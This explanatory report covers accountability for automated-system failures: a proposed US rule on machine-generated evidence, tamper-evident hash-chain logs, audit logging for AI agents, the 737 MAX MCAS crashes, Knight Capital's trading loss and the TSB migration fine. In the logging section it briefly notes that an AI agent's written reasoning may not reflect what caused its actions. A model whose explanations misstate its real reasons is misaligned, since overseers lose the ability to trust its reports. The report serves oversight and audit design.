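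The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports more than 70 written comments on the draft. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, objected that "machine-generated" would cover far more than machine learning. Defence lawyers in the NACDL (2026) warned that the rule could lock outdated technical ideas into federal law, and that states would probably copy them. Some critics feared that a rule for evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties not to use experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth replied that courts can already admit such evidence.

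Commenters also disagreed about timing. Some wanted to wait because they saw no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Horizon strengthens the second position because it suggests that faulty computer evidence may seem rare because defendants have no way to expose it. Sub-postmasters took almost twenty years to do so.

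In May 2026 the committee decided not to move forward yet. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a revised draft rule that covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that found a low error rate. The committee planned to ask technology experts about this draft at its autumn meeting and to consider whether a rule is needed at all.

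The revision addresses the complaint about breadth, but it probably would not have helped the sub-postmasters, because it defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and Horizon only added and subtracted. The original draft might not have covered Horizon either, since a shortfall is more like a bookkeeper's total than an expert's opinion. Other American rules require a party to show that a computer process gives accurate results, but Furman describes their threshold as significantly lower.

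### Making a log hard to alter

Legal rules decide who has to prove that a record is reliable. Engineers can make part of that proof easier by designing a log so that later changes are detectable. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each new hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it:

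h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. The last hash therefore depends on every entry in the log.

A toy version is simple enough to check with a calculator. Let H add the previous hash to the new entry, square the result, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose a branch takes in £500, £200 and £300 in cash, and the chain starts at 0. The first hash is the remainder of 500², which is 750. The second is the remainder of (750 + 200)², which is 215, and the third is the remainder of (215 + 300)², which is 23. Each evening the branch sends its final hash, in this case 23, to an outsider such as an auditor or a court.

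Later, somebody with remote access changes the second entry from £200 to £700. The branch's takings in the log now total £1,500, but the safe contains £1,000, so the sub-postmaster appears to have lost £500.

| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £500 | 750 | £500 | 750 |
| 2 | £200 | 215 | £700 | 824 |
| 3 | £300 | 23 | £300 | 177 |

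If the intruder changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the second hash will get 824 instead of the stored 215. A careful intruder will also replace the later hashes, making the altered log internally consistent. But the log will then end in 177, which doesn't match the 23 that the outsider holds. Deleting the third entry would not work either, because the log would then end in 215.

Unless an outsider holds the final hash, whoever controls the log can rewrite the whole chain without anyone knowing. The outsider needs only that hash, not the accounts, so the method reveals nothing about customers. The hash can show that something changed but not which entry, so investigators also need a backup copy or earlier hashes to find the alteration. Entries made after a hash is sent are unprotected until the next one is sent.

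The toy function is not secure. Square numbers leave only 499 different remainders when divided by 997, so a forger could soon find a false entry that still leads to 23. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results (a number with 78 digits). Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a bug had recorded £700 when the customer paid £200, the chain would have preserved the error, and a prosecutor could have correctly told the jury that nobody had tampered with the log. A chain also cannot prove that the system recorded every event, because a payment that never entered the log leaves no broken link.

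Horizon had bugs that produced wrong figures, and branch records did not properly identify changes made remotely. A hash chain could have exposed changes to existing entries, but not a new transaction that Fujitsu's staff added through the normal process under a branch's name. To detect false or missing entries, investigators need a source that does not depend on the same software, such as bank statements, customers' receipts or a second device.

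### What a log should contain

In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, with a companion report on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Under its principle of auditability, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during and after its work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to build logs that capture the agent's inputs, actions, results and reasoning. They ask deployers to protect those logs from tampering and set up alerts that staff can act on. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system has to keep the records consistent.

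The table lists the minimum requirements based on that principle. The requirements for a sequence number, the software version and visible corrections come from the lessons of Horizon.

| What to record | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | The order of events, and whether an entry is missing from the sequence |
| Who or what acted, and on whose behalf | Whether the operator, a support engineer or an automated process made the change |
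| Inputs, including what the operator's screen displayed | What the system and the operator could have known |
| Each action, with its exact settings | What the system tried to do, such as the amount and account for a payment |
| The output and what happened next | Whether the action succeeded, failed or had a different effect |
| For an AI agent, its plans, including those it rejected, and the information that influenced them | Whether it had considered a safer course |
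| Human approvals, changes and stop commands | Whether anyone intervened, and whether the system obeyed |
| Software version and known faults at the time | Whether a bug could explain the entry |
| Corrections as new entries, with the original kept | What the record contained before someone changed it |

The agent's reasoning needs the most caution, because an AI model's written explanation is itself an output and may not describe what caused the action. It can help investigators decide where to look, but a record of the command the agent sent is better evidence of what it did.

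More detailed logs also create risks. They can contain passwords, medical details or customers' messages, and Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may target them. Deployers therefore have good reason to restrict access, but the restrictions can also shut out defendants. In the March debate, Hansard records, Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused on the basis of a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system. An independent expert could examine the full log under a court order and disclose only the relevant parts. The sub-postmasters' experts did much the same with Fujitsu's records in the civil case, but by then many of their clients had served their sentences.

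## The Boeing 737 MAX: safety documents that counted on the pilots

The Horizon prosecutions relied on faulty records, but investigators of the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes had a reliable account from the flight recorders. Boeing's own safety assessment was weak because the company had counted on pilots to correct a software fault as soon as it appeared.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Boeing was the developer, the airlines were the deployers and the pilots were the operators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design, whereas no regulator had approved Uber's software or Tesla's Autopilot in advance.

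### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing countered the tendency partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

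The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. The software operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. It could then move the stabiliser for up to about 10 seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

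A broken sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. To end the cycle, pilots had to set two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor. That also disabled their electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

### Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left sensor. The repair firm Xtra Aerospace had miscalibrated the replacement, so it read about 21 degrees too high, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A test after installation should have exposed the error. The engineer gave investigators photographs as proof of a successful test, but KNKT established that the photographs showed a different aircraft.

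On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down three times before the captain recognised a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches. He later turned the stabiliser motor back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew landed safely, but the captain's reports did not mention the switches or the stick shaker, a stall warning that had vibrated the control column for about 96 minutes. The airline's safety department acknowledged his report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the same aircraft had crashed with a different crew.

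That crew had the same false reading from take-off. MCAS first activated when the flaps were fully retracted, and the captain soon had them extended again. Once the flaps were back up, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered it each time with his trim switches while the first officer, on his instructions, worked through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him about a minute to find. The airspeed readings were wrong, but they were not causing the nose to drop.

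The captain asked the first officer to take over 66 seconds before the recording ended. KNKT's account of the cockpit recording doesn't mention the captain explaining how much trim he had been using. In the last 54 seconds, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. Near the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (42 kg) of force. Neither pilot used the cutout switches.

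### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The left sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft failed shortly after lift-off, and its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. The table gives the sequence that Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reconstructed from the recorders in *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). A lower number on the stabiliser's scale means more nose-down.

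| Time since MCAS first activated | What the recorders captured |
|---|---|
| 0 s | MCAS moves the stabiliser for 9 seconds, from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 14 s | The captain trims up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 22 s | MCAS activates again; the captain trims up for 9 seconds and returns to 2.3 units |
| About 38 s | The crew use the cutout switches, at the first officer's suggestion |
| 43 s | MCAS activates a third time, but the stabiliser does not move |
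| 1 min 21 s | Speed passes the aircraft's limit of 340 knots |
| 1 min 56 s | The first officer reports that trimming by hand is not working |
| 3 min 11 s | Two brief electric trim inputs show that the crew have turned the motor back on |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS activates for about 5 seconds and moves the stabiliser to 1 unit |
| 3 min 44 s | The recordings end |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser almost where MCAS had put it. To hold the nose up, the crew pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) for two and a half minutes. The engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight, so the aircraft kept accelerating. At high speed, the force of the air can make the trim wheel very hard to turn.

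### The assessment that relied on the pilots

A manufacturer seeking certification lists the ways each system could fail and rates the consequences as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse the failure. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, a rating for failures that should be rare and might add to the crew's workload or reduce their control. That rating depended on how Boeing expected the pilots to respond.

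| What Boeing assumed | What the crews faced |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement | The same sensor fault set off the stick shaker and warnings about airspeed and altitude |
| They would immediately trim away the extra force on the column | The Ethiopian captain's first correction recovered 0.2 of the 2.5 units that MCAS had moved |
| They would not need exceptional strength | The Ethiopian pilots pulled with an average of 94 pounds, often both together |
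| They would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | One accident crew never used the cutout switches; the other used them but could not trim by hand |

The FAA guidance behind these assumptions called for "immediate action" but didn't specify a number of seconds. The Ethiopian crew took about 38 seconds to use the switches. The captain who saved the earlier Lion Air flight used them more than two minutes after radioing an urgency message. He had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who noticed that the aircraft was diving.

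Boeing tested pilots' response in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser without simulating a sensor fault, so the test pilots felt the nose drop without the other alarms that a bad sensor would cause. KNKT found that the simulated movement stopped at 0.6 degrees, although Boeing had extended MCAS's limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's pilots and engineers had also discussed repeated MCAS activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would correct each in turn.

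Boeing classed the failure as only major because it expected pilots to cope, so it did not have to scrutinize that assumption further with two more rigorous analyses. One examines the effects of each part's failure, and the other works backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. KNKT concluded that the first analysis could have identified MCAS's dependence on a single sensor.

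Boeing's best defence is that it followed FAA guidance and that one crew saved the aircraft with the existing procedure. But the FAA had reason to doubt that guidance, because a study it carried out with the industry in 2002 had found existing methods of assessing human error unsatisfactory. In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including requiring manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, testing assumptions about pilots with validated methods, and designing displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

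Boeing's redesign of MCAS also suggests that the company did not need to rely so heavily on pilots. MCAS now compares the two sensors the aircraft already had and activates only if they agree. It acts only once in response to a false reading, and it never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot overcome it with the control column.

### How much control the pilots had

Both accident crews had the authority to override MCAS or disconnect it. But each override with the trim switches lasted only five seconds before MCAS pushed the nose down again. This was a failure of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, because MCAS responded to a false reading rather than to the pilots' reasons for keeping the nose up.

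The Phnom Penh Post, citing the Indonesian findings, reported that the Lion Air pilots' manual and training did not mention MCAS. The pilots also had several other problems to solve because of what their instruments showed. They had about nine minutes after MCAS first activated, which might have been enough if they had known what was moving the stabiliser.

The Ethiopian case is harder to judge. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described repeated nose-down trim and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The first officer promptly suggested using the switches, which is consistent with the crew knowing the procedure. They could have reduced engine power, and they went against the directive by turning the trim motor back on. But they did so only after trimming by hand had failed, and electric trim was the obvious alternative.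 They had the authority to act, but the manual method that Boeing's procedure left them did not work in their situation.

Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian bureau's probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. In an unusual step, the NTSB (2022) published comments that Ethiopia had left out of its report. The NTSB (2023) repeated its complaint that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. French investigators also objected. Neither side was entirely detached, since Ethiopia owns the airline and the NTSB took part on behalf of the country that built the aircraft.

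The NTSB was right that the crew's actions needed more analysis, but that analysis would not excuse the design. Boeing understood MCAS and relied on pilots to handle its failures. The Lion Air pilots accepted responsibility for the aircraft without knowing that MCAS existed. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, this split in understanding leaves nobody in meaningful control.

### Investigations that do not assign blame

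Airliners carry two protected recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. French investigators read the Ethiopian recorders near Paris, at Ethiopia's request and under its supervision.

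Annex 13 keeps blame and liability out of these investigations. It also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. These rules are meant to encourage pilots, mechanics and engineers to speak openly.

American law serves the same aim by barring the use of NTSB reports in damages suits, though not in criminal cases. Litigants can obtain a cockpit sound recording only if a judge reviews it in private and decides that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial.

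Separate rules protect people who report problems before anyone is hurt. In the United States, pilots can report an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA. The FAA generally waives the penalty if they report within ten days, except for crimes and accidents. This protection achieves little if reports are incomplete or late, as Lion Air's were. Only about 5% of the reports the airline's safety department counted in December 2018 described hazards rather than events that had already happened, and KNKT judged the airline's training on identifying hazards too short.

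Trains fitted with the European Train Control System carry a "juridical recording unit", a recorder designed for use in court. It stores the train's speed and position, the messages it received from the track, the driver's actions and the brake commands, with the time of each. A common format lets investigators compare what the system permitted with what the driver did. The unit doesn't record conversation, so using it as evidence intrudes less on the crew than releasing a cockpit recording would. European railways also have independent safety investigations that do not assign blame, so the same data can be used both in court and in those investigations.

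How much candour aviation's rules encourage is hard to measure, because nobody can count the admissions that people would otherwise have withheld. Boeing told the NTSB that it had never simulated the sensor fault, a damaging admission, but it might have had to disclose that anyway. The burden on claimants is clearer, since they may have to pay experts to prove again what a public body has already established. This is hardest for families without money or access to American courts.

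Access to the manufacturer's files can make up for much of that loss. *Why Jeju Air crash victims' families are taking Boeing to US courts* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that families of people killed in the 2024 crash in South Korea are suing Boeing in the United States partly to obtain its design and certification records. They expected Boeing to argue that the case belonged in Korea. Separating safety investigations from liability is worthwhile only if courts can compel companies to disclose facts. That condition would matter just as much for the similar investigations that some people want for AI incidents.

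### Who answered for the crashes

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the prosecution. The charge concerned what Boeing had told the FAA group that assesses pilot training, not Boeing's safety assessment. Cruise was similarly charged for what it left out of a report. Judge Reed O'Connor still ruled in 2022 that the people killed in the crashes were legally victims of Boeing's crime. The families' lawyer writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that an honest account would have led to training that prevented the crashes.

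Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but his lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the system's expansion and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing had accepted responsibility in its 2021 agreement and admitted that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA, but no individual was convicted of the deception.

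Prosecutors revived the deferred case after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, deciding that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. In May 2025 the Justice Department offered a new deal that required no guilty plea, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing (WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026)). The deal included a $243.6 million fine, $455 million for safety and compliance, and $444.5 million for the families, or about $1.28 million for each person killed.

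O'Connor thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability", but he dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he had no authority to refuse, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. In May it declined to rehear the families' case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

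Boeing settled nearly all the families' civil suits. Juries set damages in three cases over the Ethiopian crash at $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August 2026. After the August verdict, only two suits over that crash remained, and the last Lion Air case had ended in February (Știrile ProTV's *Boeing, obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime*). *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Boeing accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court.

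That admission meant the families did not have to prove fault, but it also limited what they could learn. Nadia Milleron, whose daughter's case produced the $49.5 million verdict, said that Boeing's acceptance of liability had kept the trial from examining who inside the company was responsible (Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme*). The verdicts therefore set compensation for the families' losses and do not divide fault as the Key Largo jury did. The Polish airline LOT sued Boeing for $250 million in lost income, alleging fraud and negligent misstatements about the aircraft, but a jury found for Boeing.

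Organisations that were not on trial in those cases also share responsibility. The FAA revoked Xtra Aerospace's certificate. Indonesian investigators thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after its earlier faults, and found 31 pages missing from its October maintenance logs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. The FAA had accepted Boeing's assessment under guidance that allowed Boeing's assumptions, but no FAA official faced charges.

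Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, alleging that before the crashes the board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case. In August 2026 the same judge dismissed a similar suit over the Alaska Airlines accident. Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros aos tribunais* (2026) attributes the different results to what the board had done and recorded about safety before each event.

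## Knight Capital: trading rules that make firms document their control

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its computers ran trading code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. American brokers must by law document how they control their trading systems, and their regulator can penalise gaps in those documents whether or not the gaps caused a loss. By contrast, courts did not examine what Boeing's board had recorded about safety until after accidents.

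Knight developed and deployed its own software, and it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### One server out of eight

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had once done part of this work, counting the shares traded and stopping when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that the function no longer stopped when an order was filled.

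In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted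 for over half of the trading.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. The emails show that staff began receiving this warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, but not that anyone was responsible for acting on it.

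Once the trading began, Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. While trying to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse, because new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

### What a stop control has to achieve

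Knight's average loss was:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute, or about $170,000 a second

The true rate varied, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later exited the positions. The average still gives an idea of how quickly a control had to work. The last column adds the shares Knight bought to those it sold short.

| If the router had stopped after | Average loss | Average unwanted positions |
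|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $0.17 million | $2.5 million |
| 5 seconds | $0.85 million | $12 million |
| 1 minute | $10.2 million | $148 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $1.5 billion |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $6.65 billion |

Knight had a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. At the average rate, the router exceeded the limit in less than a second.

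Knight relied on people watching a screen. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened and gave no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The tool lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account mixed trades from several sources.

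No one could have reacted fast enough to keep Knight within a $2 million limit. People can control a system this fast only by making decisions beforehand, as the commander does when choosing the area and time for Article 36's artillery shell. For a broker, that means setting a limit and programming the software to enforce it.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had required such limits before the failure under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which it adopted in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that announced the rule, applies it to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

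The rule first requires controls that stop an order from leaving the firm if it would take the broker or a customer past a preset financial limit, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. A tool that reports positions after the trade does not meet this requirement.

The broker must also keep these controls under its direct control, so that customers cannot loosen them. The rule has a narrow exception, which SEC staff explained in 2014 guidance, according to the National Law Review. A broker may assign specific regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, but only if the client is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for itself.

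The broker must also keep a written description of its controls, review their effectiveness at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify annually that they comply with the rule. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule in six ways.

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Automatic limits on the firm's total exposure | Limits that could not stop an order |
| Blocks on mistaken or duplicate orders | No check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |
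| Procedures to manage the risks of trading | None for double-checking new SMARS code, retesting unused code or responding to an incident |
| A written description of the controls | A document with errors, which left out one trading desk until July 2012 |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls were effective | Reviews that never considered whether SMARS might malfunction |
| The chief executive's certification that the controls complied | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

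Each of these was itself a violation. The SEC accepted that the wording of the certificate was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive believed it certified compliance, but Knight had still broken the rule. The SEC dated the violations from 14 July 2011, more than a year before the loss, so it did not have to identify the technician or prove that anyone had been careless on the day. It called the violations "willful", which in American securities law means that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know it was breaking a rule.

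This approach makes cases easier to prove, but it groups together faults that differ greatly in importance. A correctly worded certificate would not have stopped any orders, but the SEC believed that either a second person checking the servers or a procedure for reading the emails could have prevented the whole episode.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm had lost that much about every 70 seconds, on average, during the failure. It also had to pay an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The order does not penalise any individual.

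### Testing, kill functions and records in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) gives more detailed instructions to firms that trade by algorithm. They must test algorithms away from their live systems and check every year that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. Firms must also record what each material change to the software was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

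An investigator could have learned from those records who had changed Knight's servers and whether anyone had approved the work. The records would have prevented the failure only if the person approving the work had looked at all eight servers.

Firms also need a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, says this does not have to be a single button. A kill function alone would have done little for Knight, which was making almost 1,500 trades a second, because it cancels waiting orders but cannot undo trades. A European requirement more relevant to Knight is that a system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also have alerts that sound within five seconds of a problem. Knight lost about $850,000 every five seconds on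 average.

High-frequency traders must keep a record of every order for five years. All firms covered by the regulation must compare their trading logs with those of exchanges and brokers, which gives investigators the kind of independent check that Britain's sub-postmasters lacked.

A sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022 led regulators to examine how well firms had put these controls into practice. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had controls on orders before they went out, but that these were not always robust. The briefing, which is not binding, says firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order, a check Knight did not have. It also says traders should not be able to override a firm's hard limits on their own.

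In ESMA's view, the rules on algorithmic trading apply if software set the price, timing or quantity of orders, even if a person approves each one. A trading firm therefore gains nothing by adding a nominal reviewer, whereas Uber could try to escape Article 22 of the GDPR by pointing to its human reviewers. The EU's AI Act, whose record-keeping duties fall mainly on high-risk systems, does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk.

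### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

British financial regulators can also penalise individual managers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave. Both enforce the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016. According to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), the regime has three parts: regulators approve people before they take the most senior jobs, firms certify every year that other staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their roles, and basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone.

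Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules. The regulator has to prove that the steps fell short, but a manager who kept no record of them will find it hard to defend them.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) applies this test to Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the British bank TSB. Like Horizon, TSB's system was ordinary banking software, not an autonomous system. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its customers from computers run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data was transferred successfully, but online, telephone and branch banking broke down. The problems affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to fix them all.

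SABIS, an IT business owned by TSB's Spanish parent company, had built the platform and was to run it. SABIS relied on 85 suppliers that had no contracts with TSB. Abarca was responsible for the migration and for TSB's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had previously headed.

On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident of being ready, although some tests were unfinished. It also passed on assurances from three of its four critical suppliers, and the fourth supplier's assurance followed five days later. Most of these assurances came with caveats about outstanding work. On 17 April Abarca attested that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

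The PRA concluded that SABIS's letter partly stated what SABIS hoped to do, and that Abarca had relied on it without enough checking. He did not ask for an updated letter, even though SABIS finished the remaining tests on the day he signed. He also did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after services that had moved early, including cash machines and mobile banking, had problems.

The PRA based the fine on his income for the previous tax year:

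15% × £777,357 ≈ £116,600

A 30% discount for settling reduced the former TSB executive's fine to £81,620. TSB had already paid the two regulators £48.65 million, according to Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023).

In Abarca's favour, he had played a key part in postponing the migration from November 2017, when TSB was not ready, and the PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. But he knew about the earlier problems, had the authority to demand better evidence, and had almost two weeks to do so after the letter arrived. This made him the opposite of a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. TSB had also recorded his responsibilities in advance, so the PRA could trace the failure to him without first working out who was supposed to supervise SABIS.

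### Whether such rules only breed paperwork

Critics object that these regimes reward firms for producing documents and not for controlling anything. The Knight and TSB cases give this objection some support. Knight's first review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Its staff later disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. TSB's board received a 972-page memo recommending the migration, with attestations from its executives that were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph on SABIS. Consultants had written more than 40 reports. A document can also be thorough in form and still miss the danger, as Boeing's safety assessment did when it relied on a wrong assumption about pilots.

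Yet a short document might have helped in each case. Knight needed an instruction to check every server, and TSB's board needed SABIS's letter with its caveats. A general statement that everything is in order mostly shows who signed it, so a useful record instead describes a particular check and what it found, which someone else can then challenge.

The FCA estimates that complying with the British regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that reforms could cut this by about 53%, or £230 million, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Nobody has a comparable figure for the failures that the regime prevented, so these estimates do not show whether it is worth the money.

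The British government and regulators have nevertheless decided to reduce the burden. They consulted on changes in July 2025, and the first took effect in April 2026. The FCA (2026) expected one change, ending the certification of the same person for overlapping roles, to cut certified roles by around 15%. On 22 October 2026 the FCA and PRA proposed going much further by abolishing annual certification, which covers about 139,000 people. For some senior jobs, firms would notify regulators of an appointment instead of seeking approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that this could let unsuitable people in.

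The duty to take reasonable steps would stay. Prior approval for chief operations officers would also stay, because both regulators are concerned about risks from advanced AI and cyber incidents, according to DLA Piper's *Senior Managers And Certification Regime Reform* (2026). The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the regulators hope to make the changes later that year if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

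Two of the proposals could make a case like Abarca's harder to bring. One would remove his category of senior manager, which regulators think firms have overused as a catch-all. Law firms' summaries differ on whether this would apply to banks. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification* (2026) says that firms would have to give the responsibilities to other senior managers, who might then answer for systems they understand less well. Tracing requires a named person who understands the system.

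The other proposal would let firms stop sending regulators revised statements of responsibilities, as long as they keep up-to-date versions themselves. That would save work, but after a failure the regulator would depend on the firm's own copy to establish who had been in charge. The firm could also rewrite that copy more easily if the regulator didn't already hold a dated version.

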